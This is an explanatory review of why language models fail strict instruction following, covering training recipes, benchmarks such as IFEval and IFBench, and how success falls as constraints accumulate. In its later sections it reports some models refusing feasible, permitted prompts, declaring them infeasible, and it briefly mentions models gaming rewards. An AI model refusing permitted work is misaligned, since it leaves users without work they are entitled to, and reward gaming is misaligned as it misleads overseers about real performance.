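# Strict instruction following in language models: why it fails and whether training on atomic steps can fix it

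## What counts as following an instruction strictly?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. People mostly use these models by giving them instructions in ordinary language, such as "summarise this report in three bullet points" or "read this invoice and reply with only the total". A model follows an instruction strictly when its response meets every explicit requirement, including the minor ones. Models often miss one, for example by writing four bullet points instead of three or by putting the total in a friendly sentence. A human reader may not mind, but a program that needs a bare number will fail.

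### From text predictor to assistant

A base model is a network trained to predict the next token across a huge body of text, and nothing in that training rewards obedience. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions. A base model treats an instruction as text to complete, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, illustrates with a small open model. Given an exam question, a base model may well write the next exam question.

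Further training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example responses. SFT on instructions paired with good responses is usually called instruction tuning. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for this stage and hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations and judge outputs.

Preference training comes next in the InstructGPT recipe. The contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and a separate network, the reward model, learned to predict their rankings. Reinforcement learning then made the language model more likely to produce responses that the reward model scored highly. A later method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model.

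In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) added a training stage they named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model earns a reward only if its response passes a program's check. They applied it to mathematics and precise instruction following. Verma (2026), in the practitioner's handbook *What Broke & Why*, explains that preference training optimises against a learned judge, while RLVR optimises against a program such as a unit test. This difference matters a good deal for strict compliance, because a learned judge may barely lower its score for a fourth paragraph when the user asked for three, whereas a program that counts paragraphs fails the response.

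Recent pipelines have more stages. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an open recipe from Amazon that trains a 106-billion-parameter base model in eight stages. It starts with SFT on about nine million examples, followed by reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding and instruction following, then three stages of tool use, and finally preference training. The stages are mostly ordered by how easily a model could game each reward. In the instruction-following stage, a language model grades responses against a rubric, so "reinforcement learning for instruction following" does not always mean RLVR.

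### Compliance, helpfulness and correctness

A constraint is a requirement that a response either meets or breaks. Suppose a user asks why leaves change colour in autumn and sets four constraints. The answer must have exactly three sentences, use at most 60 words, include the word "chlorophyll", and contain no commas. A model might answer: "Leaves look green because they are full of chlorophyll, the pigment that captures sunlight. When days shorten in autumn the tree stops making it and the green fades. Yellow and orange pigments that were there all along then become visible."

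This answer is accurate and clear, in three sentences and 40 words, but it fails because its first sentence contains a comma. An answer can also meet all four constraints and be nonsense: "Leaves change colour because frost freezes the chlorophyll. The frozen pigment turns red. It thaws in spring and turns green again."

Obeying the constraints is therefore separate from having the right content or being useful to the person who asked. The InstructGPT labelers rated each response's overall quality from 1 to 7, and separately marked whether it failed to carry out the correct task and whether it satisfied the constraints in the instruction.

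Some later tests score form and correctness together. In *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, Lim and Lim (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions, told them to respond with only the letter, and counted a response as correct only if it exactly matched the right label. One question asks which structure collects urine, with the bladder as option A. "Bladder" scores zero because it is in the wrong form, and "C" scores zero because it is the wrong answer, so low accuracy could come from either kind of error. To measure compliance separately, Lim and Lim also recorded how often the output was one of the permitted labels, whether or not it was the right one.

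The task and the constraint can also conflict. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tiramisu recipe in which no word may appear twice. A model can hardly obey that constraint and still write a usable recipe. A strict measure scores only whether the model met the constraint, so a high score doesn't prove that the model is a good assistant.

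### Two ways to count

Suppose a model gives *m* responses, each to an instruction with *n* constraints, and let *c*ᵢⱼ equal 1 if response *i* meets constraint *j* and 0 if it does not. He, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *From Complex to Simple*, write the two standard measures as follows:

$$\text{strict success} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\prod_{j=1}^{n} c_{ij} \qquad\qquad \text{per-constraint success} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n} c_{ij}$$

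The product equals 1 only when every factor is 1, so a response that breaks a single constraint contributes zero. The mean gives credit for each constraint met. Here are five imagined responses to the request about leaves. A is the accurate answer with the comma, and B is the one about frost.

| Response | Three sentences | At most 60 words | "Chlorophyll" | No commas | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
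| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The responses meet 17 of 20 constraints, so per-constraint success is 85%. Only B and E meet all four, so strict success is 40%. If all three misses had been in one response, per-constraint success would still be 85%, but strict success would be 80%. The gap between the two measures depends on how the failures cluster, which readers can't tell from a study that reports only per-constraint success.

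### IFEval and checking by program

Testing constraints with code goes back largely to IFEval, a benchmark that Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) presented in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. Human evaluation was slow and hard to reproduce, evaluation by another language model was subject to that model's errors, and instructions such as "write with a funny tone" have no clear standard. Zhou and colleagues therefore used only requirements that a short program can check. Their 25 types include a minimum word count, a keyword that must appear a set number of times, output in JSON, and a ban on commas.

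They then built 541 prompts by adding one to three randomly selected constraints to each of a set of ordinary requests. Because constraints that are easy alone can clash, such as five paragraphs and fewer than 20 words, they used a language model to remove illogical combinations. They also used it to vary the wording, then checked and edited every prompt by hand.

Programs that check responses can also make mistakes. If the user asks for a particular closing line and the model prints it in bold, a simple text match will miss it. IFEval therefore has a "loose" score as well as a "strict" one. The loose checker tests eight versions of each response, made by keeping or removing the font marks, the first line and the last line, and accepts the response if any version passes. This allows for an opening such as "Sure, here it is:", but it can also accept a response that breaks its word limit. Under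 the strict checker, GPT-4 in November 2023 met every constraint in 76.9% of prompts and met 83.6% of individual constraints. For PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google model, the figures were 43.1% and 55.8%.

Papers on instruction following use the same terms for different things. In IFEval, "strict" describes how tolerant the checker is, and "instruction-level" accuracy is the share of constraints met, because Zhou and colleagues call each constraint an instruction. He, Zeng and colleagues use "instruction-level" for the share of responses that meet every constraint, as do Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) in *Replay Failures as Successes*. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) matches IFEval's prompt-level accuracy to the all-constraints measure and its instruction-level accuracy to the per-constraint measure. From here on, "strict success" means that a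 response met every constraint.

IFEval is now a weak test. Pyatkin and colleagues noted that by 2025, models with as few as two billion parameters scored above 80%. They wrote a replacement, IFBench, with 58 new constraint types, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of declarative to interrogative sentences. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on it. Pyatkin and colleagues concluded that most models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 constraint types, but they also chose challenging constraints for IFBench, so the lower scores reflect difficulty as well as unfamiliarity.

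The 2026 open models do better on both. Chang and colleagues report strict success of 95.4% on IFEval and 76.9% on IFBench for Rufus-Air, against 83.0% and 33.6% for the original developer's assistant built on the same base model. Two models 12 points apart on IFEval can therefore be 43 points apart on other kinds of constraints. The comparison covers open models of roughly 100 to 120 billion parameters and does not directly measure the strongest closed models of late 2026.

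Both benchmarks also leave out what Zhang and colleagues call soft constraints, such as style or coherence, which need a judge with some understanding of the text. Using a language model as the judge brings back the reliability problem that Zhou and colleagues set out to avoid.

### Three meanings of "atomic"

One proposed remedy for these failures is to train models further on atomic instructions, the smallest pieces of larger instructions, in the hope that they will then follow the larger ones too. Researchers use "atomic" in at least three different senses.

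Lim and Lim use "atomic instruction" to mean one basic, self-contained directive, such as "respond with only the letter". Zhou and colleagues use it to mean a single checkable constraint attached to another task. He, Zeng and colleagues follow Zhou's usage when they compare "atomic" training data, where most instructions have one constraint, with "compositional" data, where most have more than three.

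A separate line of work uses "atomic" to describe a step or skill. *Laying the Foundation First?* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2024) studies arithmetic and unit conversion as atomic skills inside mathematical word problems. For example, to find how many kilometres a runner covers in a week of twelve 43.5-metre sprints, a model must multiply to get 522 metres and then convert that to 0.522 kilometres. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), an atomic task is one operation on a given state, such as inserting 4 at position 2 of the list 1, 2, 3 (counting from zero) to get 1, 2, 4, 3.

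Evidence about one of these may not hold for the others. In a longer version of the list task, a model must insert 4 at position 2, delete the item at position 0, insert 5 at position 1, and reply with only the final list. The right reply is 2, 5, 4, 3. A model that wrongly puts the 4 at the end but does everything else correctly will reply 2, 5, 3, 4. It has followed the format instruction and got two of the three operations right, but the final list is wrong. Another model may work out the correct list but wrap it in a polite sentence. Practice at giving bare answers would help the second model, but there is no obvious reason why it should help the first.

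Several constraints can apply to the same finished text, and breaking one often leaves the rest intact. For example, the stray comma in the answer about leaves did not change its number of sentences. In a procedure, each step takes the previous step's output as its input, so an early error can make later results wrong even if the model performs the later steps perfectly. He, Li and colleagues find that training models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on single operations does not reliably carry over to chains of operations. Their finding is about steps, so separate experiments are needed to test whether training on single constraints carries over to combinations.

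### How small failure rates compound

The chance of satisfying every constraint can be calculated the same way as the chance of getting every step right. If a model succeeds on each item with probability *p*, whatever happens on the others, it succeeds on all *k* items with probability *p*ᵏ. This drops below one half once *k* exceeds ln 2 / (−ln *p*). *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) derives the same rule for a chain of *N* steps. If each step fails with probability ε, the whole chain is correct with probability (1 − ε)ᴺ, which is never more than e^(−εN).

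| Success per item | All of 4 | All of 10 | All of 20 | First *k* with joint success below one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 66% | 35% | 12% | 7 |
| 0.95 | 81% | 60% | 36% | 14 |
| 0.99 | 96% | 90% | 82% | 69 |

For instance, if each item succeeds 90% of the time, six items all succeed 53% of the time and seven only 48%. When the failure rate per item is small, the number of items a model can handle before it fails more often than not is roughly 0.69 divided by that rate, so cutting failures from 5% to 1% allows about five times as many items.

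The rule assumes that *p* is the same for every item, that it does not change as items are added, and that success on one item is independent of success on the others. These assumptions may not hold. If some requests are harder than others, failures will cluster, and joint success will be higher than the rule predicts. Joint success will be lower than single-item tests suggest if constraints interfere with each other, because *p* will then fall as *k* grows.

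If the items are not independent, their individual success rates give only a range for joint success. *Odds Law* (2026) shows that the joint rate is at least 1 minus the sum of the individual failure rates and at most the success rate of the weakest item. For ten items at 0.95, the range is 50% to 95%, and independence would give 60%. In the five responses about leaves, a success rate of 85% per constraint would give 52% strict success over four constraints under independence, but the rate in the table was 40%. The measured difference from independence can be small. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), assuming a constant failure rate overestimated how often ten models completed twenty coding requests in a row without a failure by only 0.6 to 2.9 percentage points.

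This arithmetic is the best argument for training on atomic instructions. If success per item rises from 0.95 to 0.99, the failure rate on a ten-item instruction falls from about two in five to one in ten. But the argument holds only if the model keeps the higher success rate when the items appear together, and a test on isolated items cannot establish that.

To judge whether such training works, we need to answer three questions. Does the model improve on new examples of the directives, constraints or steps it was trained on? Does that improvement transfer to combinations and whole procedures that were not in the training data? And how much general ability does the model lose, given that training on something new can weaken what it could do before?

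## Do models fail single, simple instructions?

To use the compounding rule, we need to know how often a model follows an instruction given on its own. In *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, Lim and Lim found that some open models follow the simple instruction "respond with only the letter" nearly every time, while others almost never do.

### One question, three sets of labels

Lim and Lim took their questions from two standard knowledge tests. MMLU has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, each with four options. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 harder questions with up to ten options. They wrote three versions of each question, labeling the options with letters, ordinary numbers or Roman numerals, and told the model to respond with only the letter, number or Roman numeral, depending on the version. Nothing else changed, so a model that can identify the bladder as the organ that collects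 urine should be able to select it whether it is labeled A, 1 or I.

Across 20 instruction-tuned open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mean accuracy on MMLU under exact matching was 63.06% with numbers, 42.16% with letters and 32.62% with Roman numerals. Random choice would give 25%. No model scored below that with numbers, but five did with letters and ten with Roman numerals.

| MMLU accuracy (%) | Letters | Numbers | Roman numerals |
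|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 79.91 | 79.57 | 78.72 |
| OLMo-2 32B | 71.12 | 72.28 | 71.55 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 13.12 | 62.68 | 21.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.10 | 65.38 | 2.93 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47.48 | 80.60 | 8.40 |
| Phi-3 14B | 0.00 | 63.56 | 0.00 |
| Mean of all 20 | 42.16 | 63.06 | 32.62 |

The means describe few of these 20 models well. Switching the labels from numbers to letters changed the scores of ten models by no more than five points and lowered the scores of the other ten by between 13 and 64 points.

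Model size does not explain the split either. Qwen models with up to 3 billion parameters have a gap of 37 to 56 points between their best and worst label styles, while those with 7 billion or more have a gap of under 8 points. The Llama models show the opposite pattern, with gaps of about 5 points or less for the 1B and 3B versions and gaps of 65 and 72 points for the two 70B versions, though Lim and Lim tested models of that size on only 5% of the questions. Mistral's 7B model went from 8% to 45% with Roman numerals over three releases, so a developer can improve performance on a label style a good deal without making the model bigger.

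### Taking the prompt apart

In a second experiment, Lim and Lim deleted the instruction and left only the question and its options. They tested 17 of the models, all but the three largest. Mean MMLU accuracy fell by 10.84 points with Roman numerals, 5.71 with letters and 1.87 with numbers, although the fall for letters was not statistically significant. Individual models again moved in opposite directions. With letters, Qwen 7B lost 33 points and OLMo-2 32B lost 36, so the instruction had been helping them. The two smallest Qwen models gained 10 and 15 points without it. This experiment can't measure disobedience, because the models had no format instruction to disobey. Exact matching gives "A. Bladder" zero, even though it is a good reply when no format is specified.

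The third experiment kept the instruction and the question but removed the text of the answer options, leaving only labels such as "A. B. C. D." A model that always gives a permitted label should score about 25% on MMLU by chance. The same 17 models averaged 23.34% with numbers, 13.90% with letters and 12.97% with Roman numerals. Lim and Lim took these scores as proof that the models cannot execute the instruction.

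Most of the shortfall below chance must come from replies that were not permitted labels, because blind guessing over thousands of questions can't score much worse than chance. If a quarter of the valid labels were correct, about 56% of replies were valid when the labels were letters (13.90 divided by 25) and 52% when they were Roman numerals.

Some of the invalid replies may also have been sensible. A reply that the options are blank, or just the word "bladder", breaks the instruction, but the model may well have understood what it was asked to do. Lim and Lim make clear in the version of their paper published in April 2026 that they wanted the model to select a label and not to abstain or refuse.

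The fourth experiment added three worked examples to the prompt, each ending in a bare label. On MMLU-Pro, mean accuracy rose by about 3 points for both letter and Roman numeral labels and barely changed for number labels. None of these changes was significant.

### Wrong answers and invalid ones

Lim and Lim also counted valid replies, meaning those that used a permitted label, whether or not the answer was right. This count helps to explain the low scores. On MMLU-Pro, the mean share of valid replies was 98.81% with number labels, 51.22% with letters and 44.12% with Roman numerals.

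Much of the gap in accuracy therefore comes from invalid replies. With letters, only 15.00% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies were valid and 8.37% were correct, so more than half of its valid replies were correct. With numbers, nearly all its replies were valid and 39% were correct. Letters don't seem to have made the model worse at choosing answers, although it may have given valid letters mainly on the easier questions.

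Lim and Lim also counted replies that were either a permitted label or a number. The table gives the results for four models on questions with letter labels.

| Share of replies, letter labels (%) | Valid letter | Valid letter or a number | Valid letter, after three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 97.00 | 97.92 | 80.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.00 | 91.04 | 79.10 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 7.07 | 96.85 | 10.04 |
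| Phi-3 14B | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

When the prompt told Qwen 3B to respond with only the letter, it answered with a number about nine times in ten. These replies do break the instruction, so an overly strict checker can't explain the failures. A model that always answers with a number would be 100% valid with number labels and 0% valid with letters. Qwen 3B comes close to this, so its 99.96% validity with numbers probably comes more from a preference for numbers than from following the instruction. Lim and Lim trace such preferences to the base models.

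By contrast, 88% of Phi-3 14B's replies were valid with number labels, but with letter labels it almost never gave a bare letter or a number. If it instead wrote the right letter followed by the option's text, a slightly more tolerant checker would raise its score from zero to a respectable one.

The average result for worked examples hides large differences between models, which the last column shows. Adding three examples to the prompt was enough to raise Llama 3.1 8B from 15% to 79% valid letters and Llama 3.1 70B from 11% to 83% valid Roman numerals, but Qwen 14B got worse.

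Other work confirms that rigid scoring can make a model look erratic when its knowledge is stable. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) rewrote the prompts of several benchmarks in 12 ways, varying the wording, the label style and the way the prompt asked for an answer. On a set of school science questions, Gemma-2 9B's measured accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 versions. When a second language model judged the answers, accuracy stayed near 90%, with a standard deviation of about half a percentage point.

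Hua and colleagues' result suggests that changing the labels has little effect on what a model knows, but it can't show that the model followed the instruction. For multiple-choice questions, their rigid method compared the probabilities that the model assigned to each option, rather than checking for an exact match. Their judge also ignored format, so it would accept "the answer is the bladder" from a model told to give only a letter.

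Lim and Lim's 2025 conclusion that instruction-tuned models "fundamentally fail to execute atomic instructions" does not follow from their data. OLMo-2 1B, one of the smallest models they tested, gave a valid letter 99.90% of the time, and OLMo-2 32B gave valid answers at least 96% of the time in each of the three label styles. They tested no closed models, and they compressed the models they did test to 4 bits per weight to fit them on one graphics card. Compression can make a model's output worse, and without full-precision runs we can't tell how much of the gap it caused.

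In the published version, Lim and Lim use the phrase "systematic failures" in the same passage. They add there that tokenization (how the model splits text into tokens) and decoding may contribute, and that they do not claim the results extend directly to complex instructions. They also deliberately left out structured output, where software holds the reply to a fixed schema. A developer who needs one of four letters would probably use structured output.

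### Instructions that change the answer

A year earlier, in *Evaluating the Instruction-following Abilities of Language Models using Knowledge Tasks*, Murthy, Kumar and colleagues (2024) combined knowledge questions with instructions and scored the answers more leniently. They let the models reason before answering, removed stray quotation marks, and searched for the final answer even if the model left out the keyword that should have introduced it.

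In the baseline task, models had to give the label of the right answer. GPT-4o did so 81% of the time and Llama 3.1 405B 83%. When asked to print the answer's text without the label, GPT-4o scored 4 points lower and Llama 7 points lower. Qwen2.5 14B fell much further, from 75% to 55%. Some models kept giving labels, much as Lim and Lim's models kept giving numbers.

Scores dropped more when the instruction required the model to change the answer, for example by putting it in capitals, reversing it, or adding one if it was a number. GPT-4o lost 29 points on average, or 36% of its baseline score. Llama 3.1 8B lost 40 points (68%), and Qwen2.5 1.5B lost 33 (90%).

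Murthy and colleagues also included instructions that did not apply, such as adding one to any numeric answer when the right answer was a word. The model only had to leave the answer unchanged, but the strongest models of 2024 scored 10 to 15% lower on most of these instructions than when they were just told to print the answer.

They then used a program to sort the errors into knowledge errors, such as correctly capitalising the wrong option, and instruction errors, such as printing the right option unchanged. The program could classify about 80% of errors. Larger models made fewer knowledge errors, but even the strongest made many instruction errors.

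But some of these instructions are not atomic. One involves sorting the wrong options and joining their last letters, which takes several steps. Reversing a word is also hard for a model that reads tokens rather than single letters. A model may fail such tasks because it lacks the ability, even if it follows instructions well. GPT-4o's 4-point loss on printing the answer's text is a better guide to how often a strong model of that time broke a truly simple instruction.

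This objection applies even more to *When Models Can't Follow* (Young, Gillins and Matthews, October 2025), a survey that gave 20 short prompts to 256 models and found an overall pass rate of 43.7%. The hardest prompt, which only 2.7% of models passed, is a short procedure rather than a single instruction. It asks for five changes to a string in a row, including removing the vowels and reversing what remains.

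Ten of the prompts only ask the model to copy something. One reads "Output exactly: '10007'", and 66.4% of models passed it. The model doesn't have to find a prime number, because the prompt supplies it, but Young and colleagues treat this as a test of finding one and are surprised that models did better on it than on rearranging letters.

The scoring may not be sound enough to support the striking failure rate of one in three on plain copying. The copying prompt does not specify whether the quotation marks belong in the output. In another task, Young and colleagues count spaces inside a JSON array as a failure, although the prompt sets no rule about spaces. They also cut models off after ten seconds, which penalises those that reason at length. Some of their figures conflict, such as the pass rate for the JSON task, which is 5.5% in one place and 14.8% in another. The survey shows that many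 models fail short exact-output tasks, but its rates are too uncertain to use as estimates of how often models fail to follow instructions.

### What stronger models do

In newer models, the closest match to Lim and Lim's instruction comes from a counting study. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, showed 205 models a long row of identical items and told them to return a single integer with no other text. Of 45,287 replies, 8.6% broke the format. More than half of these were blank, mostly because the model reached its output limit before answering. Without the blanks, just under 4% broke the format.

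The failures were also concentrated in rows too long for the model to count. Claude Opus 4.6 broke the format in 35% of its replies, but Dai and Fan tested it on rows far longer than it could handle. A model that has lost count may write out its counting or copy the row back. So whether a model follows a simple format rule can depend on whether it can do the task. Dai and Fan also asked for a number, which was the easiest format for Lim and Lim's models.

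Stronger models do much worse when they must write an exact number of words. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave models 100 short questions and told them to answer in exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. Eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, complied 49.5% of the time. They usually came close, with an average error of 0.71 words. In the six models that the paper compared across tasks, compliance was 89.4% when any length from 8 to 12 words was acceptable, and 77.4% when the instruction was to use a given keyword exactly once. GPT-5.5 ran with its reasoning switched off, so it could not draft an answer and count the words first. Both it and Opus 4.8 are older than the strongest models of late 2026.

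Zhan and colleagues' test of JSON output has the same scoring problem. Only 13.1% of replies from six models passed, and nearly all the failures were replies that a program could not parse, not replies with the wrong fields. The checker parsed the whole reply, so it would reject a correct JSON object inside a Markdown code block, as would a program that expects bare JSON. The low pass rate therefore doesn't show that these models can't write JSON.

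Refusals can also look like careless mistakes. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) tests models on a rule that bans a particular letter. GPT-5.2 failed it 493 times, but in 443 of those cases it declined the task as infeasible and used the banned letter while explaining why. By contrast, 156 of Claude 4.6 Opus's 189 failures were real attempts that broke the rule.

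Large differences between models also persist. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) reports compliance separately for each of 21 constraints. When told to structure the text into lists with dashes, Llama 3 models complied 97 to 99% of the time, Qwen3 34% and DeepSeek-R1 7%. In Lim and Lim's tests, the models that failed were mostly the larger Llama models, and those that complied were mostly the larger Qwen models. The releases differ, but the reversal suggests that a model's compliance with one format rule does not reliably predict its compliance with another. *FireBench* (2026), which tested 11 leading models on the kinds of instructions businesses use, found that the ranking of models shifts substantially from one category to the next.

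Among results for stronger models, Zhan and colleagues' main result is the closest to Lim and Lim's, because both studies kept the requirement fixed and changed only its form. When "Answer using exactly N words" became "Avoid using any number of words other than N", compliance fell from 49.5% to 28.9%. Negative wording doesn't fully explain the drop, since a positive sentence that put the number at the end lowered compliance by 18 points in nine of the models. The wording "Your answer should have no length other than N words" lowered compliance by 12 points, even though five annotators all agreed that it required exactly N words.

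An instruction therefore has no single success rate *p* to use in the compounding rule, even for a fixed set of models. If a prompt contained two independent requirements, each as hard as the exact word count, the rule would predict that models meet both about 25% of the time with the first wording and 8% with the second.

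## What happens when many instructions apply at once?

A business that builds on a language model may set a dozen requirements for every reply. The compounding rule can predict how often the model meets all of them only if its success rate on each one stays the same when the others are present. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (August 2026), Mariya Vasileva tested this on 15 models with the Constraint Saturation Evaluation, a benchmark that puts between 1 and 12 constraints in a prompt.

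### From one constraint to twelve

The benchmark has 36 types of constraint, and a program checks each one. Some are easy, such as avoiding a given word or writing no digits. Others require an exact number of words, sentences that are each longer than the last, or the solution to a small logic puzzle in JSON. For each prompt, a generator picks a random set of constraints, discards the set if it can prove that two of them clash, shuffles the order and adds a topic. A prompt with four constraints might ask for a short essay on renewable energy in three paragraphs, without the letter "e", with no word longer than eight letters, and with the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind".

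The models met single constraints 70.7% of the time on average. As the number of constraints *k* rose, average per-constraint success closely followed this formula:

$$\text{per-constraint success}(k) \approx 72.0\% \times 0.922^{\,k-1}$$

Each added constraint therefore lowers the success rate on every constraint to about 92% of what it was. Vasileva fitted the formula to prompts with one to eight constraints, and it predicted the results for nine to twelve to within 0.2 percentage points on average. At eight constraints, per-constraint success was 40.7% and strict success was 5.7%. Strict success fell to 1.4% at twelve.

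The averages cover very different models. For six of these models, the table shows per-constraint success and the smallest number of constraints at which strict success fell below half.

| Per-constraint success (%) | 1 constraint | 4 | 8 | 12 | Strict success below half from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 90.5 | 80.2 | 53.0 | 7 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 78.9 | 83.5 | 66.3 | 37.2 | 6 |
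| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5 | 59.6 | 30.2 | 17.9 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 78.1 | 64.6 | 53.8 | 42.4 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.8 | 28.0 | 12.1 | 11.6 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.2 | 51.0 | 41.2 | 36.3 | 2 |

By three constraints, strict success was below half for 12 of the 15 models. The abstract's claim that instruction following becomes unreliable beyond five or six constraints applies only to the best two models.

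A model's success rate on single constraints is a poor predictor of its success rate on several at once. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than Claude 4.7 Opus on one constraint but less than half as well on eight. Even for GPT-5.5, the compounding rule fails if it uses the single-constraint rate. At that rate, 98.4%, GPT-5.5 would meet all of seven constraints 89% of the time, but it did so less than half the time. Most of the shortfall arises because GPT-5.5 met each constraint less often when there were six others.

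The exact thresholds depend on the test. Many of the constraints are harder than those in an ordinary business prompt, and some of the decay comes from the set-up. Vasileva limited most models to 4,096 tokens of output, which a model that reasons at length can use up before it answers. With 16,384 tokens, Claude 4.7 Opus rose from tenth place to second. Models also had to put the final answer between tags, which Gemini 3.1 Pro did only 47% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 73%. When the tags were missing, the checker scored the whole output, including any reasoning. The steep declines of these two models may therefore be due as much to tags and token limits as to the constraints.

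### Are the failures independent?

Vasileva concludes that failures on different constraints are nearly independent, so strict success is roughly the product of the individual rates. At first sight, the pooled figures don't fit this. Raising 0.407 to the eighth power gives about 0.08%, but the observed strict success rate is 5.7%, about 70 times higher.

Averaging explains part of the gap. Suppose one model meets each constraint 70% of the time and another 11.4%, and that failures are independent within each model. Their average rate per constraint is 40.7%, which would predict 0.08% strict success on eight constraints. But the first model meets all eight 5.8% of the time and the second almost never, so their average strict success is 2.9%. The same thing happens if a single model is tested on some prompts with mostly easy constraints and others with mostly hard ones.

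The 15 models do differ this much. Raising each model's rate at eight constraints to the eighth power and averaging the results gives 1.5%, most of it from GPT-5.5. Differences between models therefore explain a good part of the gap, but a factor of almost four remains unexplained.

The rest must come from within individual models. GPT-5.5 met 85.8% of individual constraints in prompts with six, which would give 40% strict success if it met each constraint independently. Its actual strict success was at least 50%, since it first fell below that level at seven constraints. Claude 4.7 Opus met 80.2% of constraints in prompts with five, which would give 33% under the same assumption, but its strict success was also at least 50%.

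For each pair of constraints, Vasileva calculated how strongly success on one went with success on the other, separately for each model and number of constraints. The measure, φ, is 1 if a model always passes or fails the two together and 0 if they are unrelated. Across 601 pairs the mean was 0.067, and just over half the pairs were within 0.05 of zero.

The strongest correlations are between constraints that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, φ was 0.50 between an exact number of sentences and an acrostic, in which the first letters of the sentences spell a word. An acrostic on "DREAM" needs five sentences, so a response with six fails both constraints.

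Even a mean correlation of 0.067 matters with eight constraints, because they form 28 pairs. In a standard model of equally correlated outcomes (the beta-binomial), it would raise the average strict success of the 15 models from 1.5% to about 2.7%. Differences between prompts can account for much of what remains. Some prompts contain mostly easy constraints, and φ does not capture this because it compares the same two constraints across prompts. The estimates of φ are also rough, because each model's φ for a pair is based on few responses. Any given pair appears in only about one in 23 random sets of eight constraints.

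Vasileva also compared strict success with the product of the constraints' average pass rates. Models beat this prediction by 26 points with one constraint but by only 1 point with twelve. With one constraint, however, the product is just that constraint's pass rate, so the prediction should match the result exactly. The 26-point gap suggests that the pass rates were averaged over prompts of all lengths, which would make them too low for short prompts and too high for long ones. The comparison therefore can't show that failures become independent as constraints accumulate.

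Most pairs of constraints can fairly be called "nearly independent", but that does not justify multiplying pooled averages. The more important finding for training is that per-constraint success falls as constraints accumulate. Vasileva argues that the only way to delay the collapse is to make models more reliable on each constraint. If so, the improvement must hold when other constraints are present.

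### Which constraints decay fastest

As more constraints were added, success rates fell twice as fast, relative to their initial levels, for constraints on structure (such as exact counts of words, sentences or paragraphs) as for constraints on which words or letters to use. Models met the paragraph constraint every time when it was alone, but only 40% of the time across all prompts. They obeyed a ban on one word 98% of the time when it was alone and 90% of the time across all prompts.

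Vasileva attributes the difference to how much a model must keep track of as it writes. Once a model has written a required word, it has met that constraint, whatever comes next. But a model that must write exactly 50 words can reach 49 and still fail by adding two more. Other constraints make an exact count harder to reach because they also limit which words and sentences the model can use.

Vasileva measured tracking by the gap between a partial-credit score and the pass rate. A 48-word response to a request for 50 words fails but gets about 0.96 in partial credit, so a large gap means that a model often comes close without fully complying. Across the 36 constraints, those with larger gaps tended to decay faster, with a rank correlation of magnitude 0.58.

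In one such near miss, Claude 4.7 Opus was asked to write seven sentences whose word counts read the same forwards and backwards. It drafted the sentences, counted the words, found mistakes and revised, but its first sentence ended up with 8 words and its last with 9. Llama 3.1 405B passed by copying its first three sentences in reverse order at the end. This avoided most of the counting, and the constraint did not forbid repetition.

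Tracking is only a partial explanation. Avoiding a letter requires attention to every word and has one of the largest gaps, but models still avoided the letter at 95% of their initial rate in prompts with eight or more constraints. In genuine attempts that failed, 71% of first violations came in the first fifth of the response, so models usually failed early rather than lapsing gradually.

Bans may also look more resistant to added constraints than they are in genuine attempts, because a model can obey a ban without doing the task. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the feasible prompts that they failed. A refusal has the wrong number of paragraphs, but it usually contains no digits and no banned word.

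### Three attempts to prevent the collapse

Vasileva tested three remedies that need no training, each on three models. The first was an instruction to plan before writing, compared with a control that had the same token budget but no such instruction. The results were nearly the same: per-constraint success followed 90.2% × 0.952^(k−1) with planning and 93.0% × 0.948^(k−1) without it. Two of the models followed the planning instruction every time, so failure to follow it does not explain the result.

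With the larger token budget, and without any planning, DeepSeek V4 Pro's strict success fell below half at five constraints rather than three. This supports the suspicion that its steep decline in the main test came partly from running out of tokens.

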